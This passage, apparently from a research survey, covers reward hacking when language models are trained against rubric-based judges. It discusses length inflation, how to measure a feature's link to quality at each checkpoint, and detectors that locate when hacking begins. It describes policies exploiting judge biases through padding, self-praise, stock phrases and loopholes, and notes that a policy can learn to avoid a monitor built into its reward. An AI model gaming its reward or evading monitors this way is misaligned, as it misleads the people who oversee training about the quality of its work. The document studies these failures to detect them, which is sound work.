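In science, most of the decline came from unhelpful or repeated material, and the trained policy addressed the user's main request slightly more often than before. Judges without a rubric disagreed about whether these answers were better overall. Out of 300 pairs, DeepSeek-V4-Pro consistently preferred the trained policy's answer in 262 and the starting model's in 3, while GPT-5.6-luna preferred the trained policy's in 15 and the starting model's in 151. In medicine, both judges preferred the starting model more often. The evidence for a reversal is therefore stronger in medicine than in science, where the result depends on how much weight a judge gives to completeness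 relative to brevity.

### Other runs that record length

Step-by-step records of both length and a held-out score are still rare. Yang and colleagues recorded four quantities every 20 steps, but not length. They tracked what they call *overclaim*, the share of all criteria that the training judge credits and the held-out judge rejects. It averaged 40 percent late in their medical run with the 8-billion-parameter model. Overclaim measures all the undeserved credit present at a checkpoint, whereas the exploitation rate covers only credit gained since the previous checkpoint.

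*SERPO* (2026) follows a Qwen3-4B model over 30 rounds of training with changing rubrics. Answers from the full method ended up 1.38 times as long as the starting model's. With fixed rubrics, answers reached 2.29 times the original length and scored lower. Length rose and fell during training, and the paper concludes that performance did not follow it directly.

Length can also fall during training. *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026) plots mean length under three rewards for a model that answers questions about sound. With ordinary GRPO, responses shrank almost to nothing because the policy could earn the reward without writing out its reasoning. With the paper's reward but no length penalty, responses kept growing without a matching improvement in correctness. The full method, which includes the penalty, kept length steady. A change in length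 is therefore a sign of what the reward encourages, and a policy can exploit a reward by writing less.

Some studies report length and quality only at the end of training. Weng, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude*, trained two models against a reward model on open-ended tasks. Their method calculates each answer's advantage from quality alone, then gives a bonus to shorter answers whose advantage is positive. With Qwen3-4B, it matched the average gain from ordinary training while using 32 percent fewer tokens, counting both reasoning and answers. Much of the text the model wrote after ordinary training was therefore unnecessary for that gain.

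But the average doesn't show that the other model, GLM-4.7-Flash, got worse at following precise instructions. After ordinary training, its score on IFBench, which tests this skill, fell from 53.0 to 40.1, while its scores from GPT-4.1 rose from 47.5 to 80.6 on creative writing and from 28.3 to 60.2 on hard prompts. Weng and colleagues tested the model only before training and after 1,000 steps, so their results can't show whether instruction following declined from the start or improved first.

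## Measuring a feature's link to quality at each checkpoint

To find out whether a policy's longer answers are its better ones, researchers have to compare several answers to the same prompt from the same checkpoint, and repeat the comparison throughout the run. The average length and quality at each checkpoint don't show this.

### The procedure

1. Choose about 300 prompts from outside the training data and use the same ones at every checkpoint.
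2. At each checkpoint, sample eight answers to each prompt with the sampling settings from training.
3. Have a held-out judge score each answer separately, without telling it which checkpoint wrote the answer.
4. Measure the features of interest. Tokens are easy to count. To count distinct claims and incorrect claims, a language model has to list the claims, merge duplicates and check each one. For repeated content, it can count the sentences that restate an earlier one.
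5. Subtract each prompt's average score at that checkpoint from the scores of its eight answers, and do the same for each feature.
6. Compute the slope and correlation between these differences, with 95 percent intervals, and plot them against the training step.

Let x be an answer's length minus the average for its prompt, and y its score minus the average for its prompt. Then

slope = Σxy / Σx²

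correlation = slope × √(Σx² / Σy²)

where the sums run over all answers at one checkpoint. The slope is the number of points that go with each extra word, and the correlation measures how closely length and score go together. Random errors in the judge's scores weaken the correlation but leave the slope right on average. Random errors in the feature, such as miscounted claims, pull both toward zero.

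GRPO makes the same subtraction when it calculates advantages, so a positive slope for the training judge's score means the next update will tend to favor longer answers. The slope for the held-out score estimates whether longer answers are better.

Three hundred prompts with eight answers each give 2,400 answers. Subtracting the 300 prompt averages leaves about 2,100 degrees of freedom, or independent pieces of information. If the true correlation is near zero, the estimate's standard error is about 1/√2,100, or 0.022, and the 95 percent interval extends about 0.04 in each direction. One answer to each of 2,400 prompts would also give 2,400 answers but no information about this correlation, because each answer's values would equal its prompt's averages.

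That standard error is accurate only if length matters equally on every prompt. If the correlation varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 0.3, the choice of prompts adds an error of 0.3/√300, or 0.017, and the total rises to about 0.028. A bootstrap that resamples whole prompts with replacement accounts for this variation. Mahmoud and colleagues drew 1,000 such samples from 300 prompts to put intervals on their score curves. These intervals don't cover chance differences between training runs, which can be measured only with repeated runs.

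We estimated earlier that a strong judge costs 2.4 cents per grading. At that rate, 2,400 scores cost about $58 per checkpoint, or $1,150 for 20 checkpoints, not including the cost of checking claims.

### An invented run with four checkpoints

In this invented run, both judges score answers from 0 to 100. The training judge's score is the held-out judge's score plus 3 points per 100 words.

| Training step | Mean length (words) | Mean held-out score | Held-out slope per 100 words (95% interval) | Held-out correlation | Training judge's slope per 100 words |
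|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 180 | 50 | +4.0 (3.5 to 4.5) | +0.30 | +7.0 |
| 100 | 260 | 57 | +1.5 (1.1 to 1.9) | +0.15 | +4.5 |
| 200 | 350 | 60 | +0.1 (−0.3 to 0.5) | +0.01 | +3.1 |
| 300 | 440 | 59 | −1.8 (−2.4 to −1.2) | −0.12 | +1.2 |

At step 0, an answer 100 words longer than another answer to the same prompt scores 4 points higher on average. This advantage is gone by step 200. At step 300, the longer answers are worse, but the training judge still gives them higher scores, so training keeps lengthening the answers.

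The averages are a much weaker warning sign. The mean held-out score drops by only one point at the end, and mean length and mean score have a correlation of 0.85 across the four checkpoints.

### Within a prompt, across prompts and across checkpoints

A correlation across checkpoints includes the trend over training. The correlations with length that Mahmoud and colleagues calculated also include this trend. The procedure above removes it by subtracting each prompt's average at each checkpoint.

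A correlation across prompts mostly reflects how the prompts differ. Suppose a simple prompt gets answers of 100 and 200 words that score 70 and 74, and a hard one gets answers of 500 and 600 words that score 40 and 44. On each prompt, the answer with 100 more words scores 4 points higher. But a line fitted to all four answers falls by almost 7 points per 100 words, because the hard prompt has longer answers and lower scores.

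The link between a feature and quality can also change when researchers compare writers. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, Lin (2026) had GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, each at three levels of reasoning effort, answer 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national exams. The same six model settings then graded all the answers against the exams' official answers and marking criteria, where these existed. Within a question, longer answers tended to score higher, and every grader's median rank correlation between length and score was between 0.60 and 0.74.

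Sonnet's answers were about 2.3 times as long as Luna's (520 characters versus 230), but their average scores were about the same (0.875 and 0.868 of full marks). At high reasoning effort, Luna's answers were less than half as long as Sonnet's and scored 0.055 higher.

Lin's explanation is that an answer can be longer because it covers more of what the question requires or because its writer uses more words for each point. Suppose a brief writer uses 50 characters for each required point and a wordy one uses 115. Each writes two answers to the same question, one covering two points and the other covering four.

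| Writer | Points covered | Length (characters) |
|---|---|---|
| Brief | 2 | 100 |
| Brief | 4 | 200 |
| Wordy | 2 | 230 |
| Wordy | 4 | 460 |

Each writer's longer answer is the better one, and length and score correlate at 0.63 over the four answers (0.45 using ranks). But on average, the wordy writer's answers are 2.3 times as long as the other writer's and no better.

The correlations in the exam study may also be too high. The graders scored an empty answer sheet, which always received zero, and Lin doesn't say whether the correlations include it. If all six writers earned the same mark on a question, adding the empty sheet alone would produce a rank correlation of 0.61.

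Like two writers, two checkpoints of a policy can differ in how many words they use to make each point. If training increases that number, answers get longer and their quality stops improving, even though the longer answers at each checkpoint are still the better ones. The within-prompt slope would not show this form of decoupling, so the plot should also include average length and average held-out score.

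Pooling responses from different models can also make length seem more important than it is. *Projecting the Emerging Mindset of SWE Agent* (2026) reports correlations between the length and the scores of conclusions that AI agents wrote about computer code. Once the analysis accounted for the model, the task and the code repository, length explained little additional variation in the scores. Some models wrote much longer conclusions than others. This problem doesn't arise at a single checkpoint, where one policy writes all the answers.

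### What can distort the slope

Late in training, a policy's answers to the same prompt may all have similar lengths. This weakens the correlation between length and quality even if quality still rises by the same amount per extra word. Suppose quality rises by 2 points per 100 words, and other differences between answers contribute a standard deviation of 5 points. If lengths have a standard deviation of 60 words, the correlation is 0.23. If the standard deviation of length falls to 15 words, the correlation falls to 0.06. The slope is 2 points per 100 words in both cases, but its standard error rises from 0.18 to 0.73.

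Models also differ from the start in how much their response lengths vary. In *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, the standard deviation of length within a prompt was 1.10 times the mean for a small base model and 0.45 times the mean for a similar-sized model that had already learned to reason at length. Correlations from two such models are hard to compare unless the researchers also report how much length varies.

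A cap on length can make long answers look worse than they are, because an answer cut off at the cap may lose most of its points. In *Singularity-Bench* (2026), where AI agents prepare other models for reinforcement learning, unfinished answers score zero. One of the resulting models hit the limit of 16,384 tokens on 78 percent of its answers to a set of competition mathematics problems. *SortedRL* (2026) partly attributes the lower scores of longer answers in its runs to answers being cut off.

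Mahmoud and colleagues capped answers at 2,000 tokens during training, which is about 8,000 to 10,000 characters at four to five characters per token. In their medical run with the weak judge, answers became 4.1 times as long. The starting model's answers averaged about 2,100 characters in a related test, so the final ones may have averaged about 8,600. Many answers late in that run may therefore have been cut off.

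The simplest check is to record which answers hit the cap and recompute the slope without them, but this discards the longest answers. Raising the cap is better. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length* raised the evaluation cap from 32,000 to 64,000 tokens for one model and found the same decline in accuracy at long lengths, so the lower cap was not the main cause of the decline.

A held-out judge that itself prefers longer answers raises the slope at every checkpoint. If the held-out judge in the invented run added 1.5 points per 100 words, its slopes would be +5.5, +3.0, +1.6 and −0.3. The last interval would include zero, so the reversal would no longer be detectable. Of the five judges Soumik tested, some strongly preferred padded answers and others slightly preferred shorter ones, so using two judges that differ in this way would help show how much the result depends on the choice of judge.

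Human ratings of a few hundred of the answers allow a more direct check. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) compares the correlation between human and judge scores before and after holding length constant, with bootstrap intervals for the difference. If the correlation drops sharply, much of the agreement came from length. People can favor length too, so a small drop doesn't rule out a length bias in the judge. Comparing the slopes of judge and human scores against length on the same answers would show whether the judge favors length more than the human raters do.

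Testing many features produces false alarms. Four features at 20 checkpoints make 80 tests, and if no feature had any link to quality, about four would still be significant at the 5 percent level by chance. The Holm–Bonferroni method corrects for this by comparing the smallest p-value with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next smallest with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. Soumik applied it to 20 comparisons of ways to reduce judges' biases. Five had p-values below 0.05, but only three passed the correction, because the fourth smallest p-value, 0.004, was above its threshold of 0.05/17, or about 0.003.

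A slope near zero can also be an average of opposite effects. For example, longer answers may be better on broad questions and worse on simple ones. Researchers can divide the prompts into types before the run and plot a slope for each type. However, halving the number of prompts raises the standard error of the correlation from 0.022 to 0.031.

A negative slope doesn't necessarily mean the judge is at fault. Liu, Chen and colleagues argued that GRPO's division by length can also make bad answers longer. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) found that a simpler training method with the same division produced longer outputs when it used both correct and incorrect answers than when it used only correct ones.

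### Changing the length on purpose

Even a precise slope doesn't show that extra words caused a change in score. For instance, a policy may write more when it is uncertain of the answer, and its longer answers would then be worse for reasons unrelated to length. To test the effect of length, researchers have to vary the length while keeping the content fixed.

*Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) contains a prompt that tells GPT-4o to make an answer about 50 percent longer with redundant phrasing and restated points, without adding new facts, arguments or conclusions. GPT-4o may not follow it perfectly. *BabelJudge* (2026) avoids that risk by appending repeated sentences, which add nothing new but are easier for a judge to notice. For *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026), six graduate students compared 250 wordier answers with the originals to check whether the rewriting had preserved facts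 and key points.

Suppose that padding the step-300 answers in the invented run by 100 words lowers their held-out score by 0.5 points. Longer answers lose 1.8 points per 100 words, so 0.5 of that loss would come from the words themselves and 1.3 from other differences between long and short answers. If padding raised the score instead, the held-out judge would be rewarding words that are useless to the reader. Researchers could use the increase as an estimate of the judge's length bonus and subtract it from the slope.

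A judge that resists padding should still reward useful additions. *Measuring Semantic Progress in Multi-turn Dialogue via Information Gain* (2026) tests an automatic score by adding text that is irrelevant, redundant, or both new and relevant. Irrelevant and redundant text changed the score only slightly, while new, relevant text raised it substantially more. The same test would work for a held-out judge.

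Rewriting usually changes more than length, since a language model may also fix typos or improve the formatting. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) corrects for this by rewriting twice. Suppose a short answer scores 60, a longer rewrite scores 65, and rewriting the longer version back to the original length gives 63. Both rewrites include the same improvements, so the 2-point difference between them is a better estimate of length's effect than the 5-point difference between the original and the longer version.

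The correction works if the unintended changes are the same in both directions and their effect on the score doesn't depend on length. The first condition may well fail here, because shortening an answer can remove a needed fact and lengthening it can't. Reber and colleagues also distinguish the effect of adding a property to answers that lack it from the effect of removing it from answers that have it. These effects could easily differ for length, since the first 100 extra words may be more useful than the next 100.

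Asking a model to write more is a weaker test because the content also changes. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) asked two models for concise, default or detailed answers to 406 clinical scenarios. The median length rose from about 500 to 1,900 characters for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and from about 820 to 2,500 for Qwen3.8-Max, and scores rose with length for both. The detailed answers probably met more of the rubric's criteria, so the result doesn't show how the same content would have scored in more words. The reversal of lengths in JudgmentBench has the same limitation.

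Researchers can also compare pairs of unedited answers of nearly equal length. *reWordBench* (2025) used pairs that differed in length by at most 3 tokens to check whether a modified reward model still led to better answers than an ordinary one. The modified model's answers won 58, 57 and 52 percent of comparisons in three settings. With only 100 to 250 pairs per setting, the standard errors are 3 to 5 percentage points, so the last result could easily be chance.

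At a single checkpoint, pairs of answers matched on length can show whether the answer with more claims is better. Eight answers per prompt form 28 pairs, so 300 prompts give 8,400 pairs. If lengths within a prompt are roughly normally distributed with a standard deviation of 60 tokens, about 280 of them will differ in length by at most 3 tokens.

### The score per added claim

A regression on several features uses all the answers. With each quantity again measured as a difference from the prompt's average, the model is

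score = a × correct claims + b × incorrect claims + c × hundreds of words

Suppose that in the invented run a is +1, b is −2 and c is −0.5 at every checkpoint. What changes is the content of the extra words:

| Training step | Correct claims per extra 100 words | Incorrect claims per extra 100 words | Resulting slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 0.25 | 5.0 − 0.5 − 0.5 = +4.0 |
| 300 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.5 − 2.8 − 0.5 = −1.8 |

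The slope reverses even though the held-out judge scores each claim and each word exactly as before. At step 0, longer answers mostly add correct claims. By step 300, they add almost as many errors as correct claims, and an error lowers the score twice as much as a correct claim raises it.

This analysis explains the slope but is still correlational. Longer answers usually contain more claims, so the estimates of a and c can be imprecise. Deleting one correct or incorrect claim from an answer and rescoring it would test a and b directly.

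### Changing the length during training

Researchers can also train a second policy to write less, but the result depends on how they do it. Weng and colleagues compared three methods that made a model's outputs about a third shorter than ordinary training did. On Qwen3-4B, averaged over three training runs, their own method kept 102 percent of the average gain in quality, while the other two kept about 75 percent. The outputs were about equally long, so length alone can't explain the other two policies' lower scores.

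Part of the difference arose because the other methods include length in the reward before calculating advantages. This can turn the advantage of an above-average-quality answer from positive to negative, so that training discourages it. In stored answers from three kinds of judges, one of these methods reversed about 12 percent of advantages on average. When Weng and colleagues set the reversed advantages to zero during training, the method kept about 87 percent of the gain, up from 75 percent, at nearly the same length. A loss of quality after a length penalty is therefore weak evidence that the missing words were useful.

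Changing the judge changes even more things at once. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) used a judge that learns to distinguish a policy's answers from human examples. With a frozen judge, mean length grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens. With a judge that kept learning during the run, it grew only from 553 to 648, and that policy won 84 percent of direct comparisons with the frozen-judge policy. The shorter answers were clearly better, but perhaps not only because of their length, since the two judges may also have trained the policies to produce different content.

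### How rarely studies report the curve

Published studies almost never plot the within-prompt link between a feature and held-out quality against training step. None of the runs with a training judge described so far has such a plot. Rafailov and colleagues use regressions to relate length to DPO's implicit reward rather than to quality, and Mahmoud and colleagues pool all checkpoints in their correlations.

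The closest example is *On the Optimal Reasoning Length*, which plots the difference in mean length between correct and incorrect answers during training on mathematics. But the training rewarded correct answers rather than a judge's opinion, and the measure doesn't separate easy problems from hard ones.

GRPO training already produces much of the necessary data, because it samples a group of answers to each prompt at every step. Weng and colleagues stored such groups from steps 100 to 900 to study how length penalties change advantages. Scoring a few hundred stored groups with a held-out judge would be enough to estimate the slope at each step without generating new answers, though the prompts would differ between steps.

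## Locating the step where decoupling begins

A slope for every checkpoint does not yet give a decoupling point, because researchers still have to choose what counts as the beginning. Three definitions fit the measurements described so far:

- *Peak*: the step at which the held-out score is highest.
- *Zero slope*: the first step at which longer answers to a prompt no longer get higher held-out scores.
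- *Gap*: the first step at which the training score has pulled ahead of the held-out score by more than a chosen amount.

In the invented run with four checkpoints, the held-out score peaks at step 200. The slope falls from +0.1 at step 200 to −1.8 at step 300, so a straight line between the two crosses zero at about step 205. The gap between the judges' average scores starts at 5.4 points and grows to 7.8, 10.5 and 13.2 at steps 100, 200 and 300. If decoupling begins once the gap has grown by 2 points, the first checkpoint to qualify is step 100, but requiring growth of 7 points moves it to step 300.

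The training judge in that run adds 3 points per 100 words, so the gap widens as soon as answers get longer, even while the longer answers are better. The gap can therefore pass its threshold before decoupling begins. The slope usually reaches zero before the held-out score peaks, but the order can reverse if the policy starts to use more words for each point.

The step at which the peak occurs also depends on which held-out score is used. In the weak-judge medical run by Mahmoud and colleagues, the panel's score peaked at step 250 and the HealthBench score peaked at step 200.

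### Stopping after two falls

The simplest way to find a peak during a run is to wait until the score has fallen. In *EvalStop*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) propose a program that stops the run after two consecutive falls in the held-out score and keeps the best checkpoint.

Zhang and colleagues report high accuracy, but only on simulated training jobs. They generated 200 jobs at a time, 80 percent of them RLHF runs, and gave each an artificial score curve. In about 60 percent of the RLHF runs, the held-out score peaked between 55 and 75 percent of the way through and then fell. In the others, it rose until the end, apart from noise. The table compares the program with two simpler rules.

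| Rule | Share of stopped runs that were overoptimized | Share of overoptimized runs stopped | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two falls in the held-out score | 98.3% | 99.3% | 1.5% |
| Training loss levels off | 57.0% | 38.3% | 24.7% |
| Stop every RLHF run at 65% of its length | 57.1% | 100% | 64.5% |

The loss rule identified overoptimized runs no better than a rule that stops every RLHF run. This is because of the simulation's design, which makes the loss level off at about the same time whether or not a run is overoptimized.

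The paper's false-alarm rate seems to include jobs other than RLHF runs. The paper describes it as the share of healthy RLHF runs stopped, but by that definition a rule that stops every RLHF run would have a rate of 100 percent, not 64.5 percent. The program stopped about 93 jobs, and 98.3 percent of those stops were correct, so it wrongly stopped one or two of roughly 69 healthy RLHF runs. That puts the false-alarm rate for those runs closer to 2 percent, which is still low.

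Overoptimization would probably be harder to detect in real runs. The simulated scores fell by 0.10 to 0.30 after the peak, whereas the panel's score in the weak-judge medical run fell by only 0.019, or 5 percent of its peak. Noise also matters more when declines are small. Raising the noise level from 0.05 to 0.12 reduced the share of overoptimized runs that the program stopped from 89 to 70 percent, and the share of its stops that were correct from 91 to 81 percent.

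Noise alone can easily produce two consecutive falls. If quality has stalled and the scores differ only by independent noise, any three successive scores have a one in six chance of being in falling order. Over ten evaluations, the chance that this happens at least once is about 77 percent. Stopping a stalled run does little harm, but noise can also cause a run to be stopped while it is still improving, if the improvement between evaluations is small relative to the noise.

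The program also needs frequent evaluations. With one evaluation per 15 percent of the run, few remain after the peak, so the program stopped almost no runs when it required four falls instead of two. Zhang and colleagues say the main validation still missing is a test on records of real training runs.

### Watching the correlation

A detector can also track whether reward and quality become less correlated. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025), in *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, did this for games and simulated robots, where a program can score performance on the true goal. One of their six detectors computes the correlation between that score and the training reward over 50 time steps. It raises an alarm if the correlation is more than 0.5 below the level expected from early training. On 2,156 episodes that experts had labeled, the six detectors together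 found 81.7 percent of the episodes with reward hacking, and 78.4 percent of their alarms were correct.

Unlike the within-prompt slope, this correlation includes shared trends over time, and it requires a true score, which essays and medical advice don't have.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* describes a related method, Evaluator Stress Tests, for language models. The method alters the policy's answers during training and compares how much the judge's score changes when the formatting is different and when the meaning is damaged. If the score changes a lot with formatting but only a little with damaged meaning, the judge is wrongly rewarding formatting, and the test can show this without a second judge.

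### A judge with a known bias

In an ordinary run nobody knows the right step, so it is hard to tell whether a detector has found it. Wang and colleagues built CHERRL, short for Controllable Hacking Environment for Rubric-based RL, to provide a known answer. It adds a bias to the judge on purpose:

training score = clean judge's score + 0.5 × b

The clean judge grades the answer against the rubric. A second judge checks for one chosen feature and sets b to 1 if it finds the feature and 0 if it doesn't. Qwen3.5-27B serves as both judges. The clean judge's score is part of the reward, so it is not strictly a held-out judge, and a policy could exploit its biases without widening the gap.

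The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on two datasets, VerInstruct for following instructions and HealthBench for medical questions. They tested four biases on each, one per run:

- *Lexical*: particular words or phrases, such as "empower" on VerInstruct or a closing "feel free to ask" on HealthBench.
- *Tone*: blessings and other warm closing phrases.
- *Self-praise*: statements that the answer is good or meets the user's needs.
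- *Format*: a fixed layout, such as exactly three headed sections.

They then located the onset of hacking as follows:

1. At each step, calculate the gap, which is the average training score minus the average clean score.
2. Among answers with a training score of at least 0.99, calculate the share that contain the shortcut, using fixed text patterns. Skip steps with fewer than 20 such answers.
3. Smooth both series by averaging over five steps, centered on the current one.
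4. Find the first step at which the gap is at least 0.08 and the share is at least 15 percent.
5. Repeat with every combination of three gap thresholds (0.08, 0.10 and 0.12) and four share thresholds (15, 20, 25 and 30 percent).
6. Take the most frequent of the 12 results as the onset, or the earliest if several are tied. Report the earliest and latest results as an interval.

Suppose the gap passes all three of its thresholds by step 90, and the share passes its four thresholds at steps 100, 103, 110 and 115. Each of those four steps is then the result for three threshold pairs. The tie goes to step 100, and the interval runs from step 100 to step 115.

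| Dataset and bias | Onset (step) | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, tone | 68 | 68–79 |
| HealthBench, lexical | 91 | 91–95 |
| VerInstruct, lexical | 116 | 115–161 |
| VerInstruct, format | 301 | 301–443 |
| HealthBench, self-praise | 460 | 460–466 |
| VerInstruct, self-praise | 478 | 478–492 |

Wang and colleagues saw no hacking with the tone bias on VerInstruct or the format bias on HealthBench. They suspect that the policy rarely produced the favored tone or format on those tasks and would have needed many more training steps to discover the bonus.

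In five of the six runs, the single number given for the onset is the earliest of the 12 results, so it is biased early. This matters most for the format bias on VerInstruct, where the share of answers with the shortcut took about 140 steps to rise from 20 to 30 percent. The evidence is far too imprecise to say that hacking began at step 301 in that run.

The rule also does not depend on whether quality has stopped rising. The gap is half the share of answers that receive the bonus, so a gap of 0.08 means 16 percent of answers receive it. Both conditions therefore measure how common the shortcut has become.

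The starting model scored 42.8 percent on HealthBench, and a policy trained without any bonus finished at 47.4. The policies trained with the lexical and tone bonuses finished at 44.4 and 43.2, slightly above the starting model, while the self-praise policy fell to 36.1. All three policies seem to have done worse than they would have without the bonuses, but only the self-praise policy ended clearly worse than it began.

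Five of the researchers also checked whether people could see the shortcuts. They rated 120 answers from four runs as showing no shortcut, a weak one or a dominant one, without knowing the training step or the score. All five gave the same rating to 85 of the answers, and at least three agreed on each of the others. This suggests that the shortcuts were easy to recognize, at least for people who had designed the experiment, but it doesn't confirm exactly when they began.

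### An agent that reads the training log

Wang and colleagues used these onsets as a reference to test a language-model agent that searches a run's log for signs of hacking. The agent is given the prompts, answers, rubrics, training scores and step numbers, but not the clean scores or the bonuses. It can read answers from any step, write and run Python code, and keep a list of hypotheses. It typically compares early and late answers, guesses at a shortcut, measures how common the shortcut is at several steps, then searches more closely where it becomes more common.

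The table gives each detector's total error over the six runs. "Outside the interval" counts only the distance from the nearest end of the reference interval.

| Detector | Total error (steps) | Error outside the interval (steps) | Runs missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent with Qwen3.5-plus | 120 | 11 | 0 |
| Agent with Qwen3.5-397B | 167 | 20 | 0 |
| Claude Code with Qwen3.5-plus | 198 | 80 | 0 |
| Claude Code with Claude Sonnet | 269 | 86 | 0 |
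| Claude Code with Claude Opus | 274 | 224 | 0 |
| Fixed monitor with Qwen3.5-plus | 217 in three runs | 172 in three runs | 3 |

The best agent was off by an average of 20 steps. Most of its total error came from the format run, where it chose step 383, well inside the wide interval. Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, had a total error of 198 steps with the same Qwen model, compared with 120 for the best agent. The special search procedure therefore seems to help, although its advantage comes mainly from one run, the lexical bias on VerInstruct.

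The fixed monitor read three examples from each of 16 evenly spaced steps, one step at a time. It missed half the runs, and its answers varied greatly between repeated trials. Giving it the training scores did not help. A closing "feel free to ask" looks harmless in a single response and becomes suspicious only when it appears far more often than earlier in training.

The agent was better at finding the step where decoupling began than at naming the cause. In the HealthBench run with the lexical bias, the Qwen3.5-plus version was 5 steps off but labeled the problem "length inflation", although the bonus was for a phrase. In the HealthBench self-praise run, the Qwen3.5-397B version came within one step of the onset but attributed the problem to a format template. If an agent reports that a policy is exploiting length, researchers still need to measure length and test the judge's response to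 it.

In an exploratory trial, an older model failed in a different way. It compared the first and last checkpoints and correctly recognized the hacking, but it put the onset at step 631, when the shortcut was already obvious. The reference onset, when the shortcut first spread, was step 116.

The agent with Qwen3.5-plus costs about five cents per run. But the comparison covers only the six runs in which hacking occurred, so it doesn't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm in a healthy run. The added biases also reward features that are easy to recognize, and answers that gradually become longer and less accurate may not have any.

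### The policy's own probabilities

Mahmoud and colleagues propose a measure that needs neither a second judge nor a known bias. Their *self-internalization gap* compares how the policy writes with and without the rubric in view. At each checkpoint, they put the rubric in the policy's instructions and sample ten answers to each of 300 prompts. They then calculate how probable the policy finds those same answers with the rubric and without it:

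self-internalization gap = average of (log-probability per token without the rubric − log-probability per token with it)

The gap is normally negative, because an answer written with the rubric in view is more probable with the rubric than without it. If the average log-probability per token is −0.5 with the rubric and −0.8 without it, the gap is −0.3, and a typical token is about 26 percent less probable without the rubric. As the gap moves toward zero, the policy is learning to write without the rubric as it would with it.

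In all four runs, the self-internalization gap followed the panel's score, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97. Both measures rose early in training, which inflates the correlations, so the timing of the peaks is better evidence. With the weak judge, the gap came closest to zero in mid-training and then leveled off or moved away again. In every run, the gap peaked within 100 steps of the panel's score.

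For the weak-judge medical setting, the researchers repeated the comparison with larger policies:

| Policy | Panel's peak (step) | Self-internalization gap's peak (step) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 250 | 250 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 200 | 200 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 400 | 325 |

The checkpoint chosen by this gap scored at most 0.13 percentage points below the highest panel score, even for the 32B policy, where it was 75 steps too early. Missing the exact peak makes little difference because the panel's curve is so flat there. Checkpoints chosen by the training score were 0.45 to 1.81 points below the highest panel score.

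The gap could also close because the answers written with the rubric got worse. To rule this out, the researchers had the panel grade these answers at ten checkpoints of each weak-judge run. The scores stayed between 75 and 83 percent in medicine and between 65 and 69 percent in science, always far above those of answers written without the rubric. Longer answers don't explain the closing gap either, because length grew most in the weak-judge runs, where the gap stopped closing.

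The method's main weakness is that the self-internalization gap can show that a policy has stopped learning the rubric's criteria, but not that those criteria are wrong. In the medical run with the strong judge, the gap kept closing until the end, yet judges without the rubric mostly preferred the starting model. The method also requires access to the policy's probabilities, and the evidence comes from one run per setting.

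### Outliers inside a reward model

A reward model turns each answer into a long list of numbers, called an internal representation, before scoring it. If a policy starts to exploit the reward model, the representations of its answers may move into an unusual region. *InfoRM* (2024) used this idea with a reward model trained to discard information that doesn't help predict human preferences.

*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) describes a measurement that researchers can repeat throughout a run. They first record the representations of answers the model gives before reinforcement learning, and calculate their mean and covariance. They then measure how far each of the policy's answers is from that mean using the *Mahalanobis distance*, which gives more weight to deviations in directions where the starting model's answers vary little.

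Suppose the representation has just two numbers, uncorrelated, with standard deviations of 1 and 2. An answer 3 units from the mean on both has a squared distance of

(3/1)² + (3/2)² = 11.25

If the starting model's answers follow a normal distribution, only about 0.4 percent of them are at least that far away. Miao and colleagues count an answer as an outlier if this figure is below 1 percent, and they track the share of outliers during training.

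Tests of the method used four language models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. In runs with an ordinary reward model, the share of outliers was low at first and then rose sharply. The policies' win rates, judged by GPT-4, also fell late in those runs. Individual answers that GPT-4 labeled as hacked for being off-target, overcautious, wordy or repetitive tended to be the outliers.

Monitoring for hacked answers this way requires the special reward model, though that model doesn't have to supply the reward. In both papers, outliers in an ordinary reward model's representation did not reliably correspond to hacked answers. Developers who already have an ordinary reward model would therefore need to train a special one to use as a monitor.

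A rising share of outliers is a reason to examine the answers at those checkpoints, but it doesn't prove that their quality has fallen. A policy that had learned to give much better answers could also move far enough from the starting model to produce outliers, while one whose answers slowly filled with padding might produce few.

Miao and colleagues also subtract the distance from the reward, which discourages the policy from writing outliers and made training more stable in their tests. But if a detector's output affects the reward, the policy may learn to avoid detection, as can happen when the reward includes a monitor for hacking. The share of outliers is then no longer an independent check.

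Other recent detectors that use internal representations don't locate a training step. *IR³* (2026) reconstructs a reward function from the answers of a trained model and a baseline, then estimates how much each internal feature contributes to hacking. This could help identify the responsible feature after a run. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) reads the policy's internal activations while it generates an answer, and often finds signs of hacking before they are visible in that answer's text.

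### How much the onset varies between runs

Two runs with identical settings can decouple at different steps because the policy samples different answers. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) measured this variation in 325 runs on programming problems with known loopholes. It defines onset as the first step at which at least half of the sampled answers exploit the loophole, a stricter standard than CHERRL's.

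In each of eight settings, ten runs were repeatedly split into two groups of five. The two groups' median onsets differed by an average of 24 percent. If decoupling typically begins at step 200, that is a difference of about 48 steps, even with five runs per group.

Deng and colleagues also built a simulator that predicts the onset before training. For each prompt, it tracks the probability that the policy will solve the problem, exploit the loophole or do something else, and updates these probabilities after each simulated batch. Fitted to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, it predicted the median onset for a 4-billion-parameter model with an average error of 11 percent. That was more accurate than estimating the onset from five real runs of the larger model, probably because the simulation averages out more chance variation. The simulator relies on automatic labels for exploited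 loopholes, and similar labels would be hard to obtain for padding or unnecessary detail.

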